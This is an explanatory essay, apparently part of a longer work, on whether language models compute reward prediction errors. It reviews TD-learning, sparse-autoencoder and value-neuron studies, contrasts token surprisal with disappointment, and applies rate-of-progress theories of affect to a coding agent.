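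Kumaran and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Stated confidence was worse at identifying correct answers, but it still helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after controlling for that probability. Each measure seems to capture part of what the model acts on.

Stated probabilities measure the size of an expectation better than choices do, because they have a scale and the model can give them before the outcome. Choices are better evidence that the expectation affects behavior, which frustration theory requires of an expectancy. But choices also depend on preferences and on habits such as repeating a failed call. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences when users specified different ones.

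An experimenter could tell lower expectations from greater caution by mixing the coding contracts with bets on a coin with known odds. If failures had made the model more cautious in general, it would decline more of both, but if they had lowered only its expectation of writing correct code, it would accept the same coin bets as before.

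## Comparing outcomes with expectations

An agent can lower its estimate of its chance of success after a failure without comparing the failure with what it expected. It could, for example, reread the record before each attempt and base a new estimate on the share of successes. Frustration theory requires the comparison. Two groups of researchers have reported signals in language models that resemble such a comparison, and both define the signal using the temporal-difference error from reinforcement learning.

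### The temporal-difference error

In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The value estimates the total reward that will follow. After each action, the agent computes a TD error like the one in PPO, but with values for actions instead of states:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

As before, r is the reward that has just arrived and γ is the discount on later rewards. Q(s, a) is the value the agent expected when it took action a in state s, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new state s′, or 0 if the episode is over.

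The agent then adds a fraction α of the error to the old value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

For example, a game might have two choices per episode. The first choice, left or right, leads to an apple or an orange and earns no points. The second choice earns points. An agent with discount factor γ = 0.99 and learning rate α = 0.1 values "left" at 5 and its best option at the apple at 8. When it goes left and sees the apple, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 8 − 5 = +2.92. The agent has earned no points yet, but the apple is better than it expected, so the value of "left" rises to 5.29. The second choice then gives only 2 points. The error is 2 + 0 − 8 = −6, and the value of that option falls to 7.4. If it is still the best option there, the error on the next visit to the apple is only 0.99 × 7.4 − 5.29 = +2.03. The low reward at the end of one episode affects the value of the first choice only in a later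 episode.

### When a model computes an error

An observer can calculate the change between two of a model's value estimates even if the model does not. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) describes a small network trained to read a value from a language model's activations by minimizing squared TD errors. The researchers' training program computes those errors, and the language model may or may not compute any of its own. Similarly, an observer can plot a fall along Qwen's value axis before the model backtracks, but this does not show that the model registers the fall.

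A model that makes the comparison itself should meet three criteria:

- Its activations contain a signed quantity when the outcome arrives, which distinguishes better than expected from worse than expected.
- The quantity scales with the prior expectation, so the same failure produces a larger negative error when success seemed likely.
- The quantity changes later estimates in the direction of the error.

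A probe is not enough to establish the first criterion. If the activations contain the outcome and the expectation separately, a linear probe can read their difference by doing the subtraction itself. Correlations can mislead too. Suppose that rewards and expectations vary independently and by the same amount. A feature that copies the reward and ignores the expectation will still correlate with the error at 1/√2, or about 0.71. To rule this out, researchers can fit

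activation = a × outcome − b × expectation

and check that both a and b are positive. For a copy of the reward, b would be 0.

Neuroscientists test the second criterion by holding the outcome fixed and changing the odds. In 2002, the neuroscientist Holroyd proposed that more surprising results cause larger brain responses, measurable with electrodes on the scalp. His group told participants their odds of finding a 10-cent reward among four options. According to The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy learning theory validated 20 years later*, the response to a missing reward did not depend on the odds. Holroyd now attributes this null result to low statistical power, citing a multi-laboratory replication, *Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing* (Paul, Angus and colleagues, 2025). The effect of expectation can be hard to detect even when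 experimenters control the odds.

For the third criterion, *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* gives an example from two macaques. They played a game like the one with the apple and the orange, except that a choice occasionally led to the unusual state. After these rare transitions, the value estimates in the caudate, a region deep in the brain, flipped between the options.

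A network with fixed weights can in principle carry out this kind of learning. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof by Wang and colleagues that a simplified transformer, with suitable weights, performs one round of TD learning in each layer:

w ← w + Σ (R + γ w·φ′ − w·φ) φ

Here φ and φ′ are lists of numbers that describe a state and the state after it, R is the reward for moving from one to the other, and w is a list of coefficients that turns a description into a value. The sum covers every step in the context, so the network learns from all of them in a single forward pass.

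The errors in this calculation differ from those of an animal. Suppose that one option has given rewards of 8, 8 and 2, and that each layer adds the average error to an estimate that starts at 0. In the first layer the errors are 8, 8 and 2, so the estimate becomes 6. In the second layer the errors are 2, 2 and −4. A rat that expected 8 before the third reward would have had an error of −6. The network's error is −4 because it compares the third reward with an estimate that already includes that reward. A TD-like signal can therefore be a step in calculating an average, with no expectation before the outcome. To rule this out, researchers would have to find the expectation at a token before the result.

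### Llama in the two-step task

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) made the first search for TD errors in a large language model. Llama 3 70B played the game with the apple and the orange, which is adapted from the two-step task in neuroscience. It completed 100 runs of 30 episodes, with its past choices and points in the context. For the first 7 episodes of each run, the software made random choices to give Llama varied experience. Afterwards Llama scored well above chance and often found the best pair of choices. The 8-billion-parameter version scored at about chance.

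The researchers compared three explanations of Llama's choices by their negative log-likelihood, which is lower when an explanation assigns higher probability to Llama's actual choices. Q-learning scored 2,729. A myopic version that considers only the immediate reward (γ = 0) scored 2,864. A model that only repeats frequent choices scored 5,745, which is worse than chance. The first choice never earns points, so a myopic learner has no basis for making it. Q-learning's better fit therefore suggests that Llama took later points into account.

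The difference per choice is small. If the totals cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning gave Llama's choice a probability of about 0.55 on (geometric) average, and the myopic model about 0.54. Even a close fit would not show which mechanism produced the choices. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) describes networks that learned to predict simulated players' choices among four options. Much of the behavior that looked like learning from reward could be predicted from past choices alone. A Llama model's average score per choice (lower is better) was 0.475 when it saw only past choices and 0.392 when it also saw the rewards, compared with 1.386 for guessing.

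Demircan and colleagues therefore looked inside the model. Each of Llama's 80 blocks represents a token with 8,192 numbers, and one number can take part in several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rewrites such a list h as a combination of features, few of which are active at once:

features = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

h ≈ W₂ × features + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping total feature activity low. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers can interpret a feature by finding the inputs that activate it most, or by changing the feature and observing the effect.

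The group trained one SAE for each block on activations from three versions of the game. In two of them, either the rewards or the effects of the first choice changed midway, which should cause large prediction errors. A feature in block 34 best matched the fitted Q-learner's TD error, with a correlation of 0.58. In plots of individual runs, its activation jumped when the game changed.

Setting the TD feature to 0 before each choice significantly lowered Llama's scores and made its choices less like a Q-learner's. Removing the feature in block 34 with the lowest correlation did not make its choices less like a Q-learner's. Fixing the TD feature at −10 instead made later activations match Q-values and TD errors much less closely.

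This is good evidence that the feature matters for the game, but several details make it weaker evidence of a prediction error:

- The researchers recorded activations at the word "pick", just before each choice, and not at the points themselves. They also averaged the TD error over the last four transitions, or two episodes. A feature that tracks how well recent episodes have gone might match this average.
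- ReLU leaves no negative values, so the feature could represent disappointment only as a dip below its usual activity, as dopamine neurons do. Setting it to 0 might then signal a large disappointment before every choice instead of removing the signal.
- The feature in the control may have been almost inactive, in which case removing it would change little. Another active feature, such as one that tracks the reward, would be a stricter control.
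- In Q-learning, a negative error lowers the value of the last choice. The intervention at −10 showed that the estimates became less accurate, but not that they fell.

The number of features searched also matters, because one of them will always match best, even by chance. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used the same method to look for uncertainty and empowerment in a game about alchemy. In *Verified knowledge extraction from language models relations*, an apparent success with SAE features in a small model disappeared when the random baseline was given an equally wide search. For the two-step task, the corresponding baseline would be the highest correlation that any feature reaches with shuffled errors. SAEs could also miss a real error signal. *Priors in time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) showed that standard SAEs assume concepts are independent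 across time, whereas a prediction error depends on what came before.

### Predicting another agent's moves

In a second experiment, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning programs to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid, with a reward of +1 for entering the goal and −1 for every other step. Llama read the record of each program's moves and rewards and predicted that program's next move, but did not choose any moves itself.

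Llama's predictions improved as the record grew, and they were better with the true rewards than with random ones. Removing the rewards made later predictions worse. Reversing their signs had a smaller effect, although reversed rewards should lead a learner away from the goal. Llama may therefore have used the unusual reward partly to locate the goal, without treating it as good.

Features matched TD errors more closely than in the two-step task. The researchers chose four features, each from a different block, that correlated with the programs' errors at 0.75 or more. Setting all four to 0 made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while removing the least correlated features barely affected them. For a better baseline than in the two-step task, the researchers also looked for features that matched a Q-learner trained on random rewards. In most blocks, the best match was still with the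 true errors.

But a network's representation of position on a grid can look like a representation of value. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in new 5 × 5 grids from a record of exploration. A linear probe accurately read each position's value from the network. It did even better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance to the goal instead of by the moves the agent could make. Further analysis suggested that the network computed the angle to the goal and moved in that direction. In branching mazes, the probe could read value only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide the network through the maze. The network seemed to solve these mazes by marking the remembered steps that lay on the path to the reward.

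Llama is much larger and had no such training, so it could have learned something different. However, a feature that represents movement toward or away from the goal would correlate with TD errors on Demircan's grid. Testing a game without spatial structure, such as a bandit task, would rule out this explanation.

### Errors without rewards

Demircan and colleagues also found TD-like features in a task without rewards. Llama read a sequence of object names generated by a random walk on a network of 15 nodes, divided into three tightly connected communities. Every node had four neighbors, so the highest possible accuracy in predicting the next name was 25 percent, and Llama reached 24.3 percent.

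TD learning can apply to this task if the agent predicts future visits instead of future rewards. For each node s, the successor representation M(s) lists how often the walk should visit every node from then on, with later visits counting for less. The error is

δ = 1(s) + γM(s′) − M(s)

where 1(s) is a list with a 1 for the current node and 0 elsewhere. When the walk crosses into another community, the expected visits to the nodes it has left fall and those to the new ones rise.

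The best features correlated with these errors at 0.60 on average, compared with 0.18 for surprise at the latest transition, a quantity close to surprisal. Removing the best feature in block 64 reduced Llama's accuracy to 18.9 percent, although TD-like signals soon reappeared in later blocks.

| Task | Who made the choices | Correlation of features with TD error | Effect of removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
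| Two-step game | Llama, after seven random episodes | 0.58 | Lower scores |
| Grid | Q-learning programs | 0.75 or more | Worse predictions of the programs' moves |
| Network | A random walk | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3 to 18.9 percent |

Llama seems to have a general method for predicting how a sequence will unfold over the longer term, which it can apply to rewards among other things. This would explain why a model that learned to predict text has TD-like features. It also means that these features don't necessarily evaluate anything, because an unexpected change of community is neither a success nor a failure.

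### Value neurons and "dopamine" neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction errors while models solved mathematics problems. They call each number in a layer's activation list a neuron. They first trained a small network to predict from all the neurons in a layer whether the answer would be right. They then kept only the neurons with the largest weights in that network. The network predicted success about as well using less than 1 percent of the neurons, which they call value neurons.

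Before the first token of the answer, predictions from value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. A linear probe on all the neurons reached 0.60, and question length reached 0.62. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the AUROC for value neurons was mostly above 0.8.

The comparison depends on the second set, the "dopamine" neurons. Xu and colleagues estimated the TD error for each paragraph of a solution as follows:

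1. They stopped the solution at the end of each paragraph and had the model complete it several times from there.
2. The share of completions with the right answer was the value at that point. At the end of the solution, they used the actual result, 1 or 0.
3. They subtracted the value before the paragraph from the value after it, with almost no discount.

If 8 of 10 completions that start before a paragraph succeed, and 3 of 10 that start after it succeed, the error is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. A second network learned to predict this number from the average activations over the paragraph, and a small share of the neurons was again enough. In the paper's examples, one of these, neuron 1517 in layer 5, peaked when a solution reached a key step and dipped when the solution went wrong.

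In an appendix, the researchers report a rank correlation of 0.281 between predicted and estimated errors, averaged over all layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. This corresponds to about 8 percent of the variation in rank. The correlation was presumably higher in the best layers. But the average covers only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, because the researchers wanted to focus on meaningful changes. Of the four thresholds they compared, 0.3 gave the highest correlation. With a threshold of 0.1, the correlation was 0.152. Smaller errors are harder to estimate from a limited number of completions, which may explain part of the drop.

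Even this weak signal improved accuracy when it was used to choose how a solution continued. Three models wrote four candidates for each next paragraph, and their average accuracy was 72.3 percent when the second network chose among them. It was 66.1 percent when the choice was random and 67.3 percent when it was based on the model's own probability that a candidate was correct. The activations therefore contain information about whether a paragraph helped.

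The target, though, is the change in the model's actual chance of success, which can differ from the change in what it expects. An undetected error produces a large negative TD error by this measure but no disappointment. The model also gets no feedback on whether its final answer was right. The experiment therefore measures changes in the chance of success during the task, whereas frustration theory requires comparing an expectation with a result, such as a test report, when it arrives.

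#### Switching off value neurons

Xu and colleagues also set the top 1 percent of value neurons in a single layer of the Qwen model to zero. The unmodified model solved 75.2 percent of the competition problems in MATH500. The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, after this change and after removing the same number of neurons with two other methods. Wanda is a pruning method that ranks weights by their size multiplied by the size of their inputs.

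| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 73.4 |

The same change in layer 2 lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0 to 52.8 percent but had little effect on two tests of factual recall (+3.6 and −3.0 points). The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are related to reward. General damage could produce the same pattern, because a long solution has more opportunities for error than a factual answer of a few words. An accuracy of 1.2 percent also seems more consistent with general damage, since a model that had lost only its estimate of success should still be able to do arithmetic.

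Xu and colleagues acknowledge a specific form of this problem. Some coordinates of a transformer's activations are far larger than the rest, and removing them can disrupt all later processing. The value neurons may overlap with these coordinates. Controls in layer 2 partly address this concern. Removing coordinates with "massive activations" left accuracy at 76.0 percent, while removing "rogue dimensions", another kind of outlier, lowered it to 65.8 percent. Xu and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the method would pick the same neurons if it used different solutions.

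To test whether the two sets of neurons are connected, the researchers removed the top 20 percent of value neurons in early layers of a larger Qwen model. The peaks and dips of neuron 1517 moved, whereas removing random neurons hardly affected them. This could happen because the model's value estimate feeds into its error signal, or because the removal damaged the model extensively. A more specific test would slightly raise the value signal before a wrong step and check whether the dip at that step deepens.

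### Whose error the model represents

The features on the grid matched the errors of the program that made the moves. A reader can follow a character's disappointment without being disappointed, and a model trained on human writing would predict that writing better if it tracked how things were going for the people described. The features may therefore represent the disappointment of any agent in the text. If so, they are not evidence that Llama compares its own outcomes with its own expectations.

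The experiments do not settle this. The grid prompt addressed Llama as "you", so Llama may have treated the program's moves as its own. In the two-step game, the history presented as Llama's own included seven episodes of random choices. The researchers also trained separate SAEs for each task, so we don't know whether the feature from the two-step game was active on the grid. They could check by measuring the same direction in block 34 while Llama reads about another player.

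Finding the same feature in both cases would not rule out an error of Llama's own. A model might use one mechanism for every agent and act on the result only when the agent is itself. It might also keep the cases apart, as it seems to do with emotion directions that separate the user from the assistant. The model's own error would have to follow the goal that the model is pursuing in the context. Three situations would separate such an error from the alternatives:

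| Situation | Error for the model's own goal | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has an 80 percent chance of winning the only prize, but the model wins it | +0.8 | −0.8, the rival's error |
| The model already knows that a box is empty when another player opens it, expecting 8 points | 0 | −8, the other player's error |
| The user asks for as few points as possible, and the model expects 2 but gets 9 | −7 | +7, an error in points regardless of the goal |

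The last test resembles the evil-persona test of Gemma's preference direction, which reversed when the prompt changed what the model favored. If an error signal reversed in the same way, it would be tied to the goal rather than to the number in the text.

Steering could then show whether the model acts on the signal. Adding a negative error after the model's own choice should make it less likely to choose that option again. Adding the same error while the model reads about another player should change its prediction of that player's next move but not its own choices.

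The mathematics experiments are better suited to this question, because the model wrote the solutions itself and its own completions defined the value. But a signal that marks bad steps in anyone's solution would pass the same tests. To distinguish the two, researchers could give a small model a partial solution written by a stronger model, including a correct step that the small model cannot continue from. The signal would fall at that step if it tracked the small model's own chance of success, but not if it tracked the quality of the solution. There is some reason to expect that it would not fall, because Ashuach's group found that a model's own activations predicted its success in mathematics no better than another model's activations did.

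## Why token surprisal is not reward prediction error

A language model works by prediction, which suggests a shorter route to the comparison that frustration theory requires. The argument runs as follows:

1. A language model constantly predicts the next token.
2. Its predictions are often wrong.
3. A wrong prediction produces a prediction error.
4. Disappointment in animals is a prediction error.
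5. So a language model constantly has errors like those of a disappointed animal.

The term "prediction error" changes meaning, from a mismatch between a probability and a token in step 3 to the difference between a reward and the expected reward in step 4. Step 3 is also flawed because a model in use can make a prediction that nothing checks.

### Surprisal and cross-entropy

The standard measure of how unexpected a token is, its surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

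surprisal = −log₂ p(token | preceding text)

Surprisal is measured in bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. Psychologists use the same quantity to study reading. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) credits Hale and Levy with the theory that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. The theory predicts that an improbable word takes extra effort whether it brings good or bad news.

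Pretraining lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprisal of the tokens in real text. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.9 and 0.01, their surprisals are 1, 2, 0.15 and 6.64 bits, and the loss is the average, 2.45 bits. Like the reward in reinforcement learning, the loss changes the weights but never enters the model's context.

When the trained model writes, the software picks each token from the model's own probabilities, so there is no outside fact for the prediction to get wrong. A test report comes from outside, but the harness adds the whole report to the context, and the software then needs only the model's probabilities for the token that follows it. The software does not have to look up the probability that the model had given to a word in the report, such as "failed".

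A model may still represent unexpectedness, because this helps it predict what comes next. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) grouped Llama-3.1-70B's activations by the surprisal of the token it had just read and averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve in order of surprisal. Steering the model toward the high-surprisal end made its next prediction less certain, and steering it toward the low end made the prediction more certain. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation.

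In a related experiment, they added tokens of different probability to the same text and measured the model's entropy, which is the surprisal it should expect on average from the next token. The change in entropy roughly followed

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

where S is the surprisal of the added token, H is the entropy before it, and a and β are fitted constants. The excess surprisal, S − H, can be negative, but its sign does not distinguish good from bad. If a model gives "passed" a probability of 0.95, the excess is +4.04 bits for "failed" and −0.21 bits for "passed". If it gives "failed" a probability of 0.95, the two numbers change places, and the unexpected success has the large positive excess.

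G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and did not study agents that read tool results, so it is unknown how this representation responds to a failed test.

### Three cases

Surprisal and reward prediction error can differ widely for events in a coding agent's run. Suppose a pass again scores 1 and a failure 0, and the model's probability for the word "passed" equals its expectation of passing.

| Event | Probability of the token | Surprisal | Reward prediction error |
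|---|---|---|---|
| "passed", at even odds | 0.5 | 1 bit | +0.5 |
| "failed", at even odds | 0.5 | 1 bit | −0.5 |
| A rare file name | 0.0001 | 13.3 bits | 0 |
| "failed", when the model predicts failure | 0.95 | 0.07 bits | −0.05 |

When two outcomes with different rewards are equally likely, they have the same surprisal but opposite reward prediction errors. Surprisal is never negative, because a probability is never above 1, so it cannot indicate that an outcome was worse than expected.

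The file name has 13 times the surprisal of the failed test, which had even odds of passing, but the name does not affect whether the code works. A name that revealed a missing library would produce a reward prediction error, because it would lower the chance of success.

An expected failure scores low on both token surprisal and reward prediction error. A stuck agent's tenth failure is similar. After nine reports of failure, another is easy to predict, so surprisal falls as the run goes badly.

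Among failures, higher surprisal always comes with a more negative reward prediction error. If the expected chance of passing is v, a failure has an error of −v and a surprisal of −log₂(1 − v). At v = 0.9, these are −0.9 and 3.3 bits. A researcher who recorded only failures could therefore mistake a surprisal signal for disappointment. Recording successes as well helps distinguish the two, because an unexpected pass has high surprisal but a positive error. At v = 0.05, a pass has a surprisal of 4.3 bits and an error of +0.95.

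Surprisal also depends on wording. Suppose passing and failing are equally likely, but a failure is equally likely to appear as "failed" or "error". Each of those words then has a surprisal of 2 bits, twice that of "passed", while the reward prediction error is still −0.5 with either word.

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, identifies valence with prediction error relative to a goal, but distinguishes this error from surprise. An agent that wants a modest reward and receives a windfall is very surprised, but its valence is positive. An agent that expects a large penalty and receives it is not surprised, but Berg counts its valence as negative. The subtraction formula gives an error of 0 in the second case, so Berg is in effect comparing the outcome with the goal rather than with the expectation.

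### The reply from active inference

Some neuroscientists would reject the sharp division between surprise and disappointment. According to predictive-processing theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the mismatch between the two. Active inference extends this idea to action by proposing that an agent acts to make its predictions come true. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel used this idea to solve the mountain-car problem, a standard reinforcement-learning test, without giving the agent any reward.

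Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, equate value with negative surprisal. They show that prior beliefs can replace the costs and rewards of ordinary decision theory. The agent expects to reach good states and acts to fulfill that expectation. For such an agent, a bad outcome is an improbable one, so surprise and disappointment coincide.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that surprise depends on the agent's model, which includes innate expectations such as not being dehydrated. An agent that avoids surprise therefore need not shut itself in a dark room, even though nothing unexpected happens there. Most animals would find being stuck in one very surprising in this sense.

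The approach has some support from human behavior. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) reports that minimizing surprise explained people's choices between two options better than maximizing reward alone. In their account, people also try to keep their options open. This result is about how people choose, and it does not imply that every improbable event is a disappointment.

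*Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) distinguishes valence from surprisal within free-energy theory. It defines valence by the rate of change of free energy, which is an upper bound on surprisal. Valence is negative while free energy rises, and disappointment occurs when free energy stops falling and starts to rise. If free energy stays constant, valence is neutral even when surprisal is high.

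#### What the reply needs

Surprise can act as disappointment only if the agent has a distribution that makes success probable because the agent prefers it, even when the evidence points to failure. Suppose this preference distribution gives "passed" a probability of 0.99 and "failed" 0.01. A failure then has a surprisal of 6.64 bits under this distribution and a pass has about 0.01 bits, so surprisal separates bad outcomes from good ones.

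But a failure costs 6.64 bits whether or not the agent saw it coming. Disappointment also depends on a realistic forecast. If the agent forecasts a pass with probability v, the cost of a failure exceeds the cost it expected by

6.64 − [0.01v + 6.64(1 − v)] = 6.63v

The excess is 6.3 bits when v is 0.95 and 0.33 bits when v is 0.05. In both cases, the excess is the reward prediction error, −v, multiplied by the same constant. Active inference can therefore reproduce disappointment, but the calculation uses separate distributions for what the agent wants and what it expects.

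Formal models usually include both predictions and preferences. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri simulated agents that crossed a small grid. The agents scored each plan partly by how far the states they predicted diverged from a preference distribution, which the designer generally has to specify in advance. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) compares two versions, one that puts accurate and biased components into a single model and one that adds a separate, biased model for the future.

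Researchers dispute whether one kind of brain state could do both jobs. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give the example of reaching for a mug. A single prediction cannot represent both that a person's hand is at their side and that they want it to be holding the mug. Theorists can give the desired state so much weight that contrary evidence doesn't revise it, but then it no longer works as a belief and can't explain how people monitor their hands while reaching. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, defend the theory with "first priors", predictions that can motivate action because they take priority over others. This still requires some predictions to favor what the agent needs over what the evidence suggests.

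### Whether token predictions express preferences

Pretraining gives a model no such bias toward success. It fits the model's probabilities to text people wrote, including records of failure. After nine failed tests, a good predictor gives "failed" a high probability as the next result, so an agent that acted only to reduce its token surprisal would have an incentive to fail again.

Reinforcement learning does bring preference and probability together in the text that a model writes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) analyzes a common form of training that rewards good answers but penalizes departures from the original model. The ideal result is

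new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers start out equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 0.5, the better answer ends up with a probability of 0.88.

The outcome of an attempt is usually in text that the model did not write. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, states that the loss should cover only the model's own tokens. For the database-querying agent in *ReToolSQL* (2026), the returned rows stay in the context, where the model can use them, but the training program leaves them out of the loss. According to *Selective Rollout* (2026), including the environment's text in the loss destabilizes training when that text is unexpected.

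Rewarding an agent for passing tests therefore does not directly teach it to predict the word "passed". The reward could still affect that prediction indirectly, because the same weights produce the agent's actions and its predictions of test results.

Some evidence suggests that preferences can affect the numbers a model produces. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 for the average amount of various things, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the first number fell on the same side of the average as the ideal. But many of the first numbers were close to 3 regardless of the question, including 3.7 for calories in a day. Since the ideal was often 0, as for lies told in a week, a tendency to answer "3" could explain much of the result.

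The second experiment is more convincing. It used an invented hobby, "glubbing", and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people with a grade for each. The first number GPT-4 gave shifted toward the hours with better grades, while its estimates of the average stayed accurate. GPT-4 could evidently keep a forecast separate from a preference, and which one it gave depended on the question. The numbers were also GPT-4's own output, not its predictions of incoming text.

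In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that language models already resemble active-inference agents but lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. A coding agent has part of this loop, because it reads the test report moments after acting. Kulveit and colleagues mainly meant a loop in which results feed back into training, which they expect would lead models to change the world to fit their predictions. Such a model would pursue success only if it predicted success.

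### A test that separates the two

Existing experiments provide only weak evidence that models represent surprise and reward error separately. On the task without rewards, features in Llama matched temporal-difference (TD) errors much better than they matched surprise. Xu and colleagues found a 0.7 percent overlap between their value neurons and neurons they had selected for predicting the next token, close to the 0.5 percent expected by chance. But neurons that help predict the next token do not necessarily encode how improbable the last one was. A direct test would vary an outcome's probability and desirability independently.

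*Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* offers an experimental design for separating improbable events from events that change beliefs. Human participants saw a shape and heard a tone before winning or losing 10 to 30 pence. At any time, only one cue predicted the result, with 90 percent reliability. When the cues disagreed, an unexpected loss gave participants a reason to trust the other cue. When both cues predicted a win, a loss was also unexpected but gave them no reason to trust one cue over the other.

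A version for language models could use a lamp that turns green or blue:

1. The prompt states the odds of each color, so that a single result gives no reason to revise them.
2. In a third of the games green wins a point, in a third blue does, and in the rest neither color matters.
3. Just before the result, the experimenters record the model's probability for each color word.
4. They then insert the result and record the activations at that word.

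These are the predicted values if the model's probabilities match the stated odds:

| Result | Probability | Surprisal | Reward prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely win | 0.1 | 3.3 bits | +0.9 |
| Unlikely loss | 0.1 | 3.3 bits | −0.9 |
| Likely win | 0.9 | 0.15 bits | +0.1 |
| Likely loss | 0.9 | 0.15 bits | −0.1 |
| Unlikely color, no points at stake | 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 0 |

A surprisal signal would be equally strong for the unlikely win, the unlikely loss, and the unlikely color with nothing at stake. A reward prediction error would have opposite signs for the win and the loss and would be zero for the color. A signal that tracked only the size of that error would respond to the win and the loss but not to the color.

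If the first four results occur equally often, surprisal and reward prediction error are uncorrelated. Reward prediction error still correlates at 0.78 with winning or losing, so researchers would again have to rule out that the signal they found is only a copy of the reward.

The probabilities recorded in step 3 would also test the active-inference reply. If the stated odds are even and the model gives "green" a probability of 0.5 when no points are at stake but 0.7 when green earns points, its preference has influenced its prediction. If the probability stays at 0.5, the model's token predictions do not favor the outcome it is trying to obtain.

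## Rate-of-progress theories of affect applied to agents

Slow progress alone can make a person unhappy about a project that is sure to succeed. Frustration theory does not easily explain this, because the expected reward is still coming. In 1990, the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed a theory that does explain it, in which affect (good and bad feelings) depends on how fast a person is approaching a goal compared with a reference rate.

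### Two feedback loops

A feedback loop measures something, compares the measurement with a standard, and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Carver and Scheier's theory has two loops that run at the same time. The action loop compares the present situation with the goal and selects actions that reduce the distance between them. The rate loop measures how fast that distance is shrinking and compares the speed with the reference rate:

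rate = (earlier distance − present distance) / time

affect ∝ rate − reference rate

The rate loop works like a car's cruise control, which opens the throttle when the car is going too slowly and lets it coast when it is going too fast. The theory predicts that people try harder when they feel bad about their progress and ease off when they feel good about it.

In the theory Carver and Scheier (1998) present in *Control Processes and Affect*, a person can feel good while far from a goal, if approaching it quickly, or bad while close to it. They contrast this with the common view that good feelings come from getting what one wants and bad feelings from failing to get it. *Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior* lists two predictions that set the theory apart: seeking a reward and avoiding a threat can each produce both good and bad feelings, and people reduce their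 effort after good progress, which is called coasting.

The reference rate varies with the situation. According to *Affect*, the next chapter of the same 1998 book, the rate can come from a deadline, competition with other people or a personal timetable. A medical student may learn steadily and still fall short of the pace the degree requires. But an outside standard affects people's feelings only if they adopt it.

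Joffily and Coricelli's free-energy account also ties valence to a rate of change, but they compare that rate with zero, so any improvement counts as good. In Carver and Scheier's theory, improvement can be too slow to count as good.

### Forty failing tests

Suppose a user gives a coding agent a program with 40 failing tests and asks it to fix them all in 16 steps, an average of 2.5 per step. The agent fixes 4 tests in each of the first five steps and 1 in each step after that. The number of passing tests is its level, the number still failing is its distance from the goal, and the number fixed per step is its rate. The distance shrinks at every step, but from the sixth step on, the rate is below the required 2.5.

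The agent could keep 2.5 as its reference rate, or it could recalculate the rate it needs to finish on time:

| Step | Tests still failing afterwards | Rate | Rate minus 2.5 | Rate needed before the step | Rate minus needed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 4 | +1.5 | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | +1.5 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| 6 | 19 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| 11 | 14 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 16 | 9 | 1 | −1.5 | 10.0 | −9.0 |

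If an agent works at a constant speed that is too slow, its shortfall stays the same when the reference rate is fixed but grows as the deadline approaches when the rate is recalculated.

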